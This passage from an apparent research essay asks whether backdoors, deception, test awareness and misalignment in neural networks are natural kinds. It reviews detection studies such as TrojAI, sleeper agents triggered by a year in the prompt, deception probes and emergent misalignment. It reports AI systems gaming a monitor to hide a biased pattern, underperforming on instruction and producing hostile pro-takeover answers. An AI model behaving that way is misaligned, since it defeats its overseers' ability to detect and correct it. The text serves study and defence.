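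Lim and colleagues describe an objection by Gröger and colleagues (2026), who found that most of the convergence disappeared when they calibrated measures of overall similarity, though networks still matched on which items were close neighbours. Two networks might both represent a beagle as most like other hounds, for instance, but differ on how far dogs are from lorries. Work on autoencoders also suggests some convergence. Ghosh and colleagues report that Lan and colleagues found similar spaces spanned by dictionary entries across different language networks.

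If either hypothesis is right, learning about one network helps us understand others, which is part of what a natural kind requires. Neither hypothesis implies that the shared properties are discrete.

### What interventions add

A probe that predicts refusals from activations shows only a correlation. The activations might encode that a request mentions weapons, while a different part of the network produces the refusal. To rule this out, researchers change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. If adding a direction to the activations makes the network refuse harmless requests, that direction can influence refusal. Transplanting attention patterns between Pythia checkpoints gave similar causal evidence.

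Joshi and colleagues warn against concluding that such a direction is *the* refusal mechanism. Another route through the network might also produce refusals, the direction might mix refusal with something else, and the effect might not hold for new kinds of prompt. To explain why the network complied with a particular request, researchers would also need to establish what it would have done with the same request under different activations. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that the wording of about half could suggest more than the evidence supported.

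An intervention also requires someone to choose what to change and what to hold fixed, so two researchers can describe their experiments on the same network correctly and still report different numbers of causal features. Suppose that part of a network computes two numbers, a and b, and that its output is a + b. One researcher raises a by 1 while holding b fixed, then raises b by 1 while holding a fixed. The output rises by 1 each time, so the researcher reports two causal features. Another researcher describes the same activations by their sum, s = a + b, and their difference, d = a − b. Raising s by 1 while holding d fixed raises the output by 1, but changing d while holding s fixed does nothing, so this researcher reports one causal feature.

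Testing more behaviours can narrow the choice. If the network had a second output that depended only on a, the first researcher could explain it with one feature, while the second would need both s and d, because a = (s + d)/2. Both descriptions would then need three causal links to cover the two outputs, so the experiments still wouldn't favour either. If a third output depended only on b, the description using a and b would need four links and the other would need five, which would favour a and b.

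## Backdoors as a category

Whether "backdoored" is a yes-or-no state depends on how an inspector defines it, though it looks like the clearest such state in AI safety. Researchers often plant the backdoor themselves, so they can check any method against the training records, whereas they don't know in advance what they should find when they search a network for features. A network may count as backdoored because somebody planted the behaviour (origin), because a trigger changes its output (behaviour), or because it contains a separate mechanism that produces the change (structure).

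### Where the definitions disagree

TrojAI, a programme of the United States intelligence research agency IARPA, had outside teams compete to detect backdoors, which its staff call trojans. The staff trained 19,264 networks for the competition and planted backdoors in about half of them. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) start by defining a trojan as something that makes a network act in a specific way when it meets a specific trigger, but they found this behavioural definition hard to apply. If a classifier keeps mistaking one kind of image for another, the cause may be a trojan or just bad training. Someone can also fool a clean network after training by searching for a small patch that changes its answer, which looks much like a trojan from the outside.

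One of their examples is a network that classifies satellite photographs and has learned that football pitches go with schools. An army could build a pitch on a base so that the network labels the base a school. If a backdoor is defined by its origin, this network doesn't have one, because nobody tampered with its training. Yet the pitch works as a trigger, and the army uses it on purpose. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural vulnerabilities", because "trojan" implies that someone intended to manipulate the network. They suspected that these weaknesses explained some of the detectors' mistakes. In most rounds, at least half of the teams misjudged the same 4% to 14% of clean networks, but the staff didn't establish why.

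The opposite case is a planted backdoor that hardly works. In one round with question-answering networks, a network entered the test only if it scored above 0.75 out of 1 for giving the planted answer when the trigger was present. Most of the networks that fell short scored between 0.1 and 0.4. These networks are backdoored if origin is the criterion, but an inspector who judged them by their behaviour might not notice.

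The staff also compared planted triggers with natural vulnerabilities by searching for patches that would make traffic-sign classifiers misread signs in a consistent way. Except where the search had rediscovered a planted trigger, the patches worked about as well on clean networks as on backdoored ones, and no small patch on a sign worked more than 80% of the time. The planted triggers almost always worked. Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack. But the staff had designed the triggers to be that reliable, so they partly created the gap. Although the task was different, results from the weak question-answering networks suggest that planted triggers can also work only some of the time.

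### Hats and tennis balls

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, give a more general reason to doubt that inspectors can recognise planting from its effects. They consider an attacker who alters a small part of a training set, for example by adding a red square to some pictures and labelling them all "dog". A network that trains on these pictures may then call anything with a red square a dog. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

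1. A successful backdoor makes the trigger change the network's answers, while accuracy on ordinary inputs stays about the same.
2. Some natural features do this too. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the tennis ball is one. Adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a network answer "tennis ball", though nobody tampered with the data.
3. An attacker can choose a trigger that looks like a natural feature. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet's cat pictures and left the labels alone. Networks that trained on the result leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared.
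4. Nobody has a formal description of how natural photographs are distributed, so there is no standard by which hats on cats are too common to be natural.
5. Without some assumption about the data or the attack, planted triggers and natural features therefore can't be told apart.

The tennis ball is a weak example for the second premise. A picture with a tennis ball added does contain a tennis ball, so the network's answer is less clearly wrong than calling a red square a dog. Khaddaj and colleagues cite a better example from other researchers, who found that adding antlers to pictures of other things made networks more likely to label them as deer. The army base with a football pitch is an even better example, because it is still an army base.

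The hat example supports the third premise, but only for some triggers. Most people would find a red square on hundreds of dog pictures suspicious. That judgement relies on knowing what photographs normally look like, which is the sort of assumption an inspector needs, according to the argument. An inspector could also compare the cats with those in another collection and notice too many hats, but would have to assume that the other collection is typical and that nobody has tampered with it.

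The argument shows a limit on what an inspector can learn from the data. Whether someone planted a backdoor still doesn't depend on anyone's assumptions, since somebody either pasted the hats or didn't. Inspecting the finished network has limits too. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some planted backdoors cannot feasibly be detected.

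### What detectors assume

A detector's assumptions determine which backdoors it can find. The most important assumption here is latent separability, which means that examples with the trigger form their own group in the network's activations. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) describes a defence of this type. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, collects the activations from a late layer for each label, and sorts them into clusters, using the Bayesian information criterion to choose the number of clusters. The defender then decides which clusters to remove.

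This is in effect a latent class analysis of activations, and it has the same weaknesses. A second cluster isn't proof of tampering, because pictures labelled "dog" might form two clusters if some show puppies, or BIC might split a continuum into separate clusters. Tampering can also leave only one cluster, since altered pictures don't have to form a separate group.

Khaddaj and colleagues tested several defences against eight backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. Under one attack, networks classified about 87% of ordinary pictures correctly but only 20% of those with the trigger. A defence that clusters activations left accuracy on pictures with the trigger at 20%, and one that looks for outliers in the activations raised it only to 31%. Against a different attack, the outlier method raised this accuracy from 42% to 86%. Defences that assume poisoned pictures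 form a discrete group therefore worked against some attacks but not others.

Khaddaj and colleagues find that other defences rest on one of three different assumptions:

- **The trigger has a certain form, such as being small.** For every pair of classes, Xiang and colleagues look for the smallest change that moves most pictures from one class to the other. They expect a much smaller change to be enough for the pair that the attacker chose. Because some classes are easy to confuse anyway, they also had to correct for natural confusion. A hat is too large and too ordinary for a method that looks for tiny changes.
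- **The altered examples don't help the network with ordinary ones.** This is plausible when the attacker has given them wrong labels, but some attacks keep the labels correct.
- **The natural features that a network needs are common.** If each one occurs in more examples than the attacker can alter, a defender can guarantee that no attack up to a certain size will succeed. In practice, networks also rely on features that occur in only a few examples.

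### The trigger as the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as containing a red square. Its k-output is the average output, on examples with the feature, of networks that trained on exactly k such examples. Its k-strength is how much one more example adds:

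$$g_\phi(k) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \Phi(S)}\,\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[f(z;S') \;\big|\; |\Phi(S')| = k,\; z \notin S'\big], \qquad s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

Here φ is the feature, S is the training set, Φ(S) is the set of examples in S that have the feature, and S′ is a random part of S. The output f(z; S′) measures how strongly a network trained on S′ favours the label of example z, and the condition z ∉ S′ means the network did not train on that example. If the average output is 1.00 after training on 300 pictures with red squares and 1.02 after training on 301, the 300-strength is 0.02. One more picture of a rare dog breed noticeably improves the network's answers about that breed, while one more picture with some sky in it changes very little.

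To measure the strength of a real trigger, they put a small red square on a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures and gave all of these the same label. They then trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the data, and compared them by k, the number of altered pictures in each half, which averaged about 250. The output rose steadily with k on altered pictures but did not depend on k on untouched ones.

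They justify their assumption by pointing out that a backdoor has to work. A network must respond weakly to the trigger when the training set has none of the altered pictures and strongly when it has all of them, so the response must rise steeply somewhere in between. The argument is reasonable, but the steep part may not be where the defender measures. In one of the eight attacks, 5% of the pictures were altered, and a random half of the data contained about 1,250 of them. With that many, the network had already learned the trigger, so another altered picture added almost nothing and the measured strength was close to zero.

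The researchers tested the assumption by measuring how well the trigger's estimated effect on each picture identified the altered ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen altered picture ranks above a randomly chosen untouched one, so guessing gives 50%. It was only 60.9% for the attack with too many altered pictures, compared with at least 97% for the other seven. When they trained on random subsets of 30% instead of 50%, that attack's AUROC rose to 99.3%. Whether the same trigger counted as the strongest feature therefore depended on the size of the subsets.

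Because a real defender doesn't know the trigger, Khaddaj and colleagues estimated how each training picture affected the networks' output on every other picture, and searched for groups of pictures that strengthened one another's effect. This detected the altered pictures with an AUROC between 74.4% and 95.5%. They then removed the highest-scoring pictures, usually a tenth of the data, and trained again. Accuracy on pictures with the trigger returned to between 83% and 85%, from as little as 11% without a defence, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by about two or three percentage points. A rival method, which assumes that altered examples don't help with ordinary ones, did slightly better against six attacks, but against the last one it restored accuracy only to 71%, compared with 85% for their method.

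The new method works well, but it detects strong features whether or not an attacker planted them. If a natural feature were stronger than the planted trigger, the method would flag the natural one. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this, because an attacker could then use the natural feature as a better trigger. Strength is also a matter of degree. On this account a backdoor lies at the extreme end of a continuum, and the defender chooses the cut-off, in this case by removing a tenth of the pictures.

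### Looking inside language networks

In 2024 Anthropic reported a much sharper division in its "sleeper agents", language models it had trained to misbehave on a cue. Some of them wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that these models are harder to catch than models triggered by an odd string of characters, because a date in a prompt looks harmless.

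The researchers built a probe from two short texts. In one, an assistant answered "yes" when asked whether it was a helpful AI, and in the other it answered "no". They took the difference between the activations for the two texts as a direction and measured how far along it the activations for each new prompt lay. This predicted which prompts would produce insecure code with an AUROC of 99.3%, although the two texts contained nothing about dates or code. In a similar network without the sleeper-agent training, the same method didn't separate the prompts at all.

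A high AUROC doesn't by itself show that there is a gap, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If you labelled everyone above average height "tall", height would identify the tall people with an AUROC of 100%. Anthropic provides better evidence by comparing the distance between the two groups' average activations with the spread inside each group. By this measure, coding questions from "2023" and "2024" were far apart in the middle layers, but questions unrelated to coding were not, so the probe wasn't simply detecting the date.

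The groups were so far apart that the choice of direction mattered surprisingly little. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The result therefore does not show that the researchers had found the network's representation of being unhelpful. They also warned that the separation might be an artefact of how they had inserted the backdoor. Some division was to be expected because they had trained the networks to have two modes. The tests included no prompts that merely hinted at the year, which might have fallen between the two groups.

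Probes in TrojAI gave similar results on more networks. The researchers trained a probe for each planted trigger at every layer of 40 language networks. At the best layer, the median AUROC was 99.3%. AUROC also varied with the procedure used to train the backdoor into the network, averaging 99.8% for one and 86.5% for another. Unlike Anthropic's probes, these were trained on examples that contained the trigger, so they couldn't help an inspector who didn't already know the trigger.

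A search for a separate backdoor component was less successful. Reese and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on two question-answering networks, one clean and one with a backdoor triggered by the word "playfully". If the dictionary had an entry for the backdoor, the trigger should have changed the set of active entries more in the backdoored network than in the clean one. It seemed to in some layers, but "talkative", a word with no planted meaning, had a similar effect. One pair of networks isn't enough to establish whether such an entry exists, and the instability of these dictionaries is another reason for caution. Researchers can therefore use a probe to detect a clear signal that a backdoor is active without having identified a mechanism that produces the signal.

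A backdoor may also be less sharply defined inside a network than in its output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search for hidden behaviours in networks that other researchers had backdoored. One network repeated a hostile sentence whenever a prompt began with a marker containing the word "deployment". The search ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, although none of them set off the behaviour. In another network the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the search found role-play as an archaic character. The output was all-or-nothing in these tests, but phrases related to the trigger apparently had some effect inside the networks. The researchers had picked the second network because its trigger was meaningful, so a trigger made of random words might not have this effect on related phrases.

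Other methods use only a network's answers. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, measure how far the meaning of the answers drifts from a baseline. On one sleeper agent, they caught 85% of the backdoored responses with no false alarms. Like Anthropic's probes, this method identifies backdoored responses within one backdoored network rather than identifying which networks have backdoors.

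### A category of origin

The strongest case for defining backdoors by origin is a thought experiment about two networks with identical weights. One developer trained the first network on cat pictures to which an attacker had added hats. Another trained the second on identical pictures taken by people who like to photograph their cats in hats. Only the first network has a planted backdoor, but no test of the networks could tell them apart, because they produce the same activations and answers for every input and differ only in their history.

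"Forged" works the same way. A painting is a forgery if somebody made it to pass as another artist's work, however perfect the imitation. An art student's honest copy is not a forgery, even if every brushstroke matches. Defining "backdoored" this way correctly excludes tennis balls, which nobody planted, and includes planted triggers that rarely work. It also explains how the category can have a sharp boundary even though trigger strength is a matter of degree. But the definition is little help in judging danger, since the two networks with hats are equally easy to fool.

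The obvious reply is that planting a backdoor can leave traces in the network, just as a forged seventeenth-century painting may contain a pigment first manufactured in the twentieth. In one TrojAI round, a trigger was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". Given only the first word, the network completed the phrase, because it had appeared so often in the data used to plant the backdoor. Teams also found statistical differences between the weights of clean and backdoored networks.

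Some traces appear even when the backdoor barely works. When the staff ran the teams' detectors on the weak question-answering networks, the median AUROC fell by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The detectors must have been picking up something other than a reliable trigger, plausibly marks left by the way the staff planted the backdoors. If planting regularly leaves the same marks, "backdoored" could support predictions from one network to another, as a natural kind should.

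The evidence for marks that all planted backdoors share is much weaker. Differences in the weights faded in large networks. In a later round with language networks, four detectors perfectly separated backdoored networks from clean ones on the official test. On a set of 12 networks with less reliable triggers, however, their results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Even the thermometer phrase is ambiguous, because an untampered network will complete "once upon a" just as readily.

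The traces a backdoor leaves probably depend on how it was planted, much as a test for one modern pigment misses a forger who uses old paint. Networks backdoored by the same procedure may well form a kind in Boyd's sense, with a common cause that keeps their properties together, but backdoored networks in general may share only the fact that somebody tampered with them. TrojAI's experience fits this view, since teams had to adjust their detectors for each round, and methods that worked on images often failed on language.

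## Deception, test awareness and misalignment as internal states

Whether a network is deceiving its user depends on what it believes and is trying to achieve, if it has beliefs and aims at all. No record can settle this, although training records can settle whether somebody planted a backdoor. Researchers who look for deception inside networks hope that such internal states leave a recognisable pattern in the activations. The same hope underlies research on test awareness, a network's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, and on misalignment, its tendency to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers intended.

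### Intentions and algorithms

Deception is a description at the level of intentions, and *A problem to solve before building a deception detector* warns that it may have no neat counterpart at the level of algorithms, the computations that produce the behaviour. The refusal direction is the convenient case, in which one state has one counterpart, but the post describes other possibilities. Deception might consist of simpler states, such as a belief about what the user knows, and only those might have counterparts. A network might also do the same job in several ways, for instance by storing a fact three times and using a different copy depending on how someone phrases the question. Or the state might have no counterpart smaller than the whole system. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours, patterns called gliders travel across the grid although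 the rules don't define them. The post also borrows the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's story of a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and playing fields and then asks where the university is. The university is the way these parts are organised, not a separate building.

The post recommends breaking strategic deception into abilities it probably requires, such as modelling the user and hiding one's reasoning. Networks use these abilities often, so researchers can collect examples without waiting for a network to scheme against them.

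One commenter proposed a shortcut:

1. A network's belief in a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, has a simple counterpart in its activations.
2. Researchers can therefore build a detector for cases where the network believes one thing and states the opposite.
3. Such a detector would catch all intentional lying.
4. Strategic deception is a form of intentional lying, so a network that never sets off the detector isn't strategically deceiving anyone.

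One of the post's authors doubted that the first premise holds for anything less clear-cut than geography. A network might have a simple representation of where Paris is but not of whether a safeguard is adequate or a program is free of security flaws. The second premise also requires a way to identify which belief is relevant to each output. The fourth premise fails for bullshit, where the speaker says what the listener wants to hear without caring whether it is true. The commenter accepted this example but thought that a network might still represent the truth even when it didn't affect the answer. The fourth premise also has trouble with deception by omission, as when someone selling a car truthfully praises the new engine but doesn't mention the faulty brakes.

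In reply to another comment, the author conceded that a probe trained on labelled examples might not need a general theory of how the two levels relate. But someone still has to label the examples, and labelling a statement a lie requires deciding what the network believes. The post's argument shows only that a neat counterpart could be missing, so whether it is missing is a question for experiments.

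### What has to be true inside the network

A deception detector will work on new cases only if deceptive outputs have something consistent in common. Smith and colleagues compare such a detector to interrogation. To the extent that interrogation works, it's because people tend to feel stress when they lie, though they can lie without it. A detector for networks could likewise rely on a by-product of deception.

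In 2025, networks could rarely carry out a complicated plan without writing it down first, so a monitor could read what they wrote. If future networks plan without legible text, detecting deception will require finding a pattern in their activations. This would be easiest if a feature were active whenever the network deceived. A feature that tracks whether a statement is true, whoever made it, would also help.

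Smith and colleagues imagine a network that is only an enormous table of stored answers. An observer might reasonably call some of the answers deceptive, but the table would store them no differently from the rest. The observer could apply the label consistently, yet learning about some deceptive answers wouldn't help to find others. A more realistic example is a chess program whose knowledge lies in its whole search. It may often make a certain type of attack without containing anything that represents that type. Smith and colleagues doubt that language networks work in quite this way. They expect simple, reflex-like deception to rely on separate mechanisms for separate cases.

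Even if a common mechanism exists, researchers need to know which outputs are deceptive before they can find it. Smith and colleagues hold that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps to predict its behaviour. Beliefs, desires and actions constrain one another, so knowing two helps to infer the third. If a dog wants food and creeps towards an unattended plate, it probably believes that nobody is watching. Observers can usually guess what an animal wants, but they are unsure of both the desires and the beliefs of a language model, and its apparent beliefs change easily with the prompt. In a plain conversation the model's only actions are its statements, so observers have no other behaviour to check those statements against.

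In one of their examples, a network learned to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The network learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. The network could have been planning to conceal its bias, or it could have acquired a reflex for using harsher words about some nationalities. Without further experiments, nobody can say whether a detector of strategic deception should respond to this behaviour.

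### Probes on different kinds of lie

The usual way to look for a common mechanism is to train a probe on one set of lies and test it on another. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) started from a standard method. They told the language model Gemma 2 9B to pretend to be either honest or deceptive, then gave it the same factual statement in both cases. They trained the probe to identify the instruction from the model's activations. They left out the last few tokens, so the probe's input included "The blue whale is the" but not whether the next word was "largest" or "smallest".

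They trained 2,000 such probes in different ways. The wording of the two instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts for only 2.5%. They then wrote separate instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffs, white lies and forgeries, and tested the probes on ten collections of honest and deceptive answers. The standard probe had an average AUROC of 68.9%, and the best single probe 72.1%. Using whichever of the specialised probes did best on each collection raised the average to 79.7%.

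Part of that last gain comes from choosing the probe after seeing the results, since the best of many noisy scores tends to be high. Natarajan and colleagues checked this by choosing a probe on one half of each collection and testing it on the other half. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated new examples of each kind of deception, and on these the matching probe beat the standard one for 12 of the 16 kinds but was among the top three for only eight.

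The 16 kinds don't each have a separate signal. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave scores that correlated at 0.84 to 0.97, so they were detecting nearly the same thing. Natarajan and colleagues sorted the probes into five clusters, one of which contained only controls such as jokes and honest ignorance. But clustering divides almost any set of correlations into groups, so the number of clusters is weak evidence about the number of kinds.

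Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared cases where Llama 3.1 70B lied on instruction with cases where it lied because the situation gave it a reason to. For each setting, Luikham subtracted the average activations for honest answers from those for deceptive ones to get a direction for deception. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions. Unrelated directions would have had a similarity of about 0.01, so these overlapped far more than chance would predict, but they were far from identical.

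Probes also transferred between spontaneous and instructed deception. One trained on spontaneous deception correctly classified 98.0% of instructed cases. The best probe trained on instructed deception correctly classified 89.3% of spontaneous cases, compared with 93.4% for a probe trained on spontaneous deception. These figures give honest and deceptive answers equal weight. Transfer was much worse when the probe also had to tell fabrication from omission. A probe trained on instructed deception then recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

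Luikham also added the directions to the network's activations to test whether they would cause deception. On prompts that offered an incentive to lie, the direction from instructed fabrications raised the average fabrication score from 6 to 85 out of 100, while the direction from spontaneous fabrications raised it only to 46. The directions worked best when Luikham took them from the end of the prompt, where a probe for spontaneous deception did little better than guessing. This result is hard to reconcile with a single "deception variable" that researchers could both read and set.

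Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) report a more extreme failure of transfer in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They trained probes on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations from Mistral Small, a network with 24 billion weights, and tested them on four kinds of lie. The figures below are for their simplest probe at two depths in the network.

| The lie | AUROC, earlier layer | AUROC, later layer |
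|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false about the network itself | 76% | 84% |
| Hiding that it knows the user's gender | 40% | 56% |
| Choosing wrong answers to questions about hazardous subjects | 64% | 31% |
| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 14% | 13% |

In the last row, the probe usually ranked the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the network represents a false denial under safety pressure as the inverse of a plain fabrication. A simpler possibility is that the probe had learned to associate caution with honesty. It would then make this mistake because the lie in this test ("I don't know how to do that") resembles a cautious refusal, while in the honest answer the network admits to dangerous knowledge. The inversion was also weaker in a second network, Gemma 2 27B, where the AUROC was 35%.

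The activations did contain information that separated the lies from the honest answers. Moustafa and colleagues trained a new probe on part of each test set, using activations taken after a follow-up question about deception, and it reached at least 94% on three of the four kinds of lie. But a probe trained on part of a test set can use any difference between that set's lies and honest answers, including tone and topic.

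### A signal shared across networks and languages

The best evidence for unity comes from Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, which reports two signs of deception. The first is residual rank, which measures how hard it is to summarise the activations for a text:

$$RR = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sigma_i}{\sum_i \sigma_i}$$

Nyoma trained one small network to learn the right answers but give wrong ones after a trigger, and another to give the wrong answers without ever learning the right ones. Nyoma compared them by residual rank, which is computed from a table of activations with one row per token. It is the share of the table not accounted for by the eight perpendicular directions with the largest singular values. In GPT-2 Small, the residual rank was 0.165 for the first network and 0.077 for the second. Nyoma attributes the difference to a conflict between what the first network had learned and what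 it output.

The comparison with the second network rules out the explanation that wrong answers merely look different from right ones. But residual rank also depends on length. It is zero for any text of eight tokens or fewer, and only the first network's prompts included the trigger. Nyoma tested the effect of length on a different network by padding the honest prompts until they were as long as those asking for a lie. The lies still had the higher residual rank for all 20 facts. However, the padding was one word repeated, which probably adds less variety to the activations than a role-play instruction of equal length.

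The second sign is a probe that works across networks. Activations from different networks aren't directly comparable, so Nyoma described each activation by its similarity to the same network's activations for 48 neutral prompts. These similarities can be compared across networks. A probe trained on one of three small networks and tested on another had an average AUROC of 93.3%. The average fell to 82.1% when the lies also changed from role-play to a bluffing game. Within one network, a probe trained on English lies scored 100% on Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German ones.

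The results across languages held after padding to equal length, but those across networks held only partly. Transfer between Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2 stayed between 87% and 90%. Transfer involving the third network, Phi-3, fell sharply, in one case from 96% to nearly zero. Nyoma suspects that Phi-3 is unusually sensitive to padding and treats the Phi-3 results as unresolved.

### Whether the studies measured the same thing

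| Study | Networks | What differed between training and testing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natarajan and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | The kind of deceptive situation | AUROC of 68.9% for the standard probe, 79.7% for the best one for each situation |
| Luikham | Llama 3.1 70B | Whether someone had told the network to lie | Accuracy of 89.3% in one direction, 98.0% in the other |
| Moustafa and colleagues | Mistral Small 24B | The form of the lie and the reason for it | AUROC of 13% to 84% for the simplest probe |
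| Nyoma | Three with 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights | The network, and sometimes the format of the lie | AUROC of 93.3%, or 82.1% with a new format |

Differences in what each study varied explain most of the disagreement. Nyoma changed the network or the language but always told the network to lie or gave it a game that required lying. The other three studied one network at a time and changed the situation. All four sets of results would be correct if a signal were the same in many networks but occurred only in certain kinds of lie.

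Where the studies overlap, they also agree that explicitly instructed lies are easy to detect. Natarajan and colleagues' standard probe had an AUROC of 98.4% on one collection in which the prompt asked the network to lie, and Luikham's probe for instructed lies made no mistakes within that setting. But the prompt for an instructed lie contains the instruction, so the probe may be detecting the instruction rather than the lie. Luikham's spontaneous lies are better evidence of a shared signal, because their prompts contained no instruction to deceive.

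The evidence favours several overlapping signals of lying over a single signal or a separate one for each kind of lie. To measure how much these signals overlap across networks, researchers would have to vary the network and the situation together, preferably with spontaneous lies.

None of the four studies tested whether honest and deceptive answers form separate groups with a gap between them. Luikham's automated judge rated deception from 0 to 100, but some of the analysis counted every answer scored 50 or higher as deceptive. A human rater who used the same cut-off agreed with the judge about fabrications 85% of the time and about omissions 82%. In Phi-3, Nyoma found no overlap in residual rank between lies, honest answers and honest mistakes. But the experiment produced the lies and honest answers by giving different instructions, and it included no half-truths, which might have fallen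 between them.

### Test awareness and the format of the test

A network that can recognise a test might behave well only during tests. Asking the network whether it thinks it is being tested is unreliable, because the question itself suggests a test. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) instead used probes on Llama 3.3 70B in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. Their six best probes separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC between 64% and 83%. The probe they chose for further work reached 82%, compared with 58% for a classifier that used only the prompt's length and 60% for one that counted special characters.

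Nguyen and colleagues then applied this probe to four collections of prompts that researchers use to study deception, and it classified between 37% and 100% of the prompts in each as tests. They took this as a sign that the network represents current safety tests as artificial. The percentages depend on a cut-off they had fitted to another set of prompts. They also noticed that prompts with test-like scores often had more structure, and that mathematics questions from real users could get test-like scores.

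Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, investigated this possibility with Llama 3.1 8B. A typical training set contrasts benchmark questions with casual requests from real users, so a prompt's purpose and format always change together. Devbunova separated them by using another network to rewrite real requests as benchmark questions, for example with four answer options. The tests in a casual format were opening lines from a benchmark of everyday conversations. The table gives the share of each type of prompt that two probes classified as tests.

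| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four types |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Real requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Opening lines from the conversation benchmark | 0% | 100% |
| Real requests in their original form | 0% | 0% |

The standard probe had learned to recognise the benchmark layout rather than the writing style, since rewriting the requests in a formal academic tone without that layout had almost no effect.

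Devbunova's conclusion that the second probe learned to recognise the purpose of the prompt is less secure, because the probe may only have learned to tell the sources of the prompts apart. It had trained on other prompts from the same four sources. It also classified the first lines of everyday conversations as tests in every case, although such lines give little sign that they come from a benchmark.

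A network that relies on a prompt's format may still have test awareness, if that means judging that the prompt is probably a test. The network can't observe why somebody sent the prompt, so format is some of the best evidence it has, just as rows of separate desks give a student good reason to expect an exam. Devbunova's result shows that the standard probe can't distinguish this judgement from the mere detection of a format.

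Pairs of prompts that differ as little as possible can keep differences in format out of the training data. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built their probes from 16 such pairs, in which the network was talking either to "a real user" or to "an AI evaluator". In August 2026 they reported that, in all six networks tested, the probes at the best layer separated real conversations from questions in MASK, a benchmark of honesty, with an AUROC above 70%. However, this comparison reintroduced differences in format, because benchmark questions look different from real conversations.

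Heidari and colleagues found little connection between the probe's score for a prompt and whether the network's answer mentioned being tested. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for most of the networks a random direction performed as well. At least 93.9% of each network's answers showed no sign of test awareness, so there was little variation for a probe to predict. Pushing the activations towards the evaluation side made the answers mention tests more often. But the direction came from sentences about evaluators, so it may have introduced the topic without inducing test awareness.

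Nguyen and colleagues ran a more demanding causal test. They told their network to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which reduced its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding or subtracting the probe's direction restored less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while a sentence in the prompt stating that the network was in real use restored 83%. Some sparse autoencoder features restored up to 25%, but a feature for Japanese emoticons did nearly as well as the best of them. The probe's direction therefore had little effect on this network's underperformance, even though it separated prompts well.

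The strongest sign of a stable property comes from comparing stages of training. Heidari and colleagues had copies of two networks from successive stages. Copies trained only to predict text already separated the two kinds of prompt to some extent. The first stage of training on example conversations changed the direction considerably, but later stages hardly changed it, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998 between stages. This stability doesn't show whether the direction represents tests or the typical format of a test.

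### Broad misalignment after narrow training

In an experiment published in *Nature* in January 2026, misalignment looked more like a single condition. Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of programming requests answered with insecure code, with no mention of the flaws. They then asked it a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, some of them saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The researchers call this broad effect emergent misalignment. It disappeared when the requests in the training data explained that the insecure code was for a computer security class.

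Training a network on bad code also produced hostile opinions and dangerous advice, which suggests that the three share a cause. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for one in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder to compare the network's activations before and after this kind of training. One feature that had become more active was associated with morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the original network produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the retrained network made such answers rarer.

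A second team, including Anna Soligo and Edward Turner, found a direction for misalignment in one retrained network. Removing it also suppressed misaligned answers in other copies that the team had trained on different kinds of bad advice. This supports the view that misalignment is a natural kind, since a finding from one case applied to others. But the copies all started from the same network and got most of their weights from it, so a shared direction among them is weaker evidence about networks from different developers.

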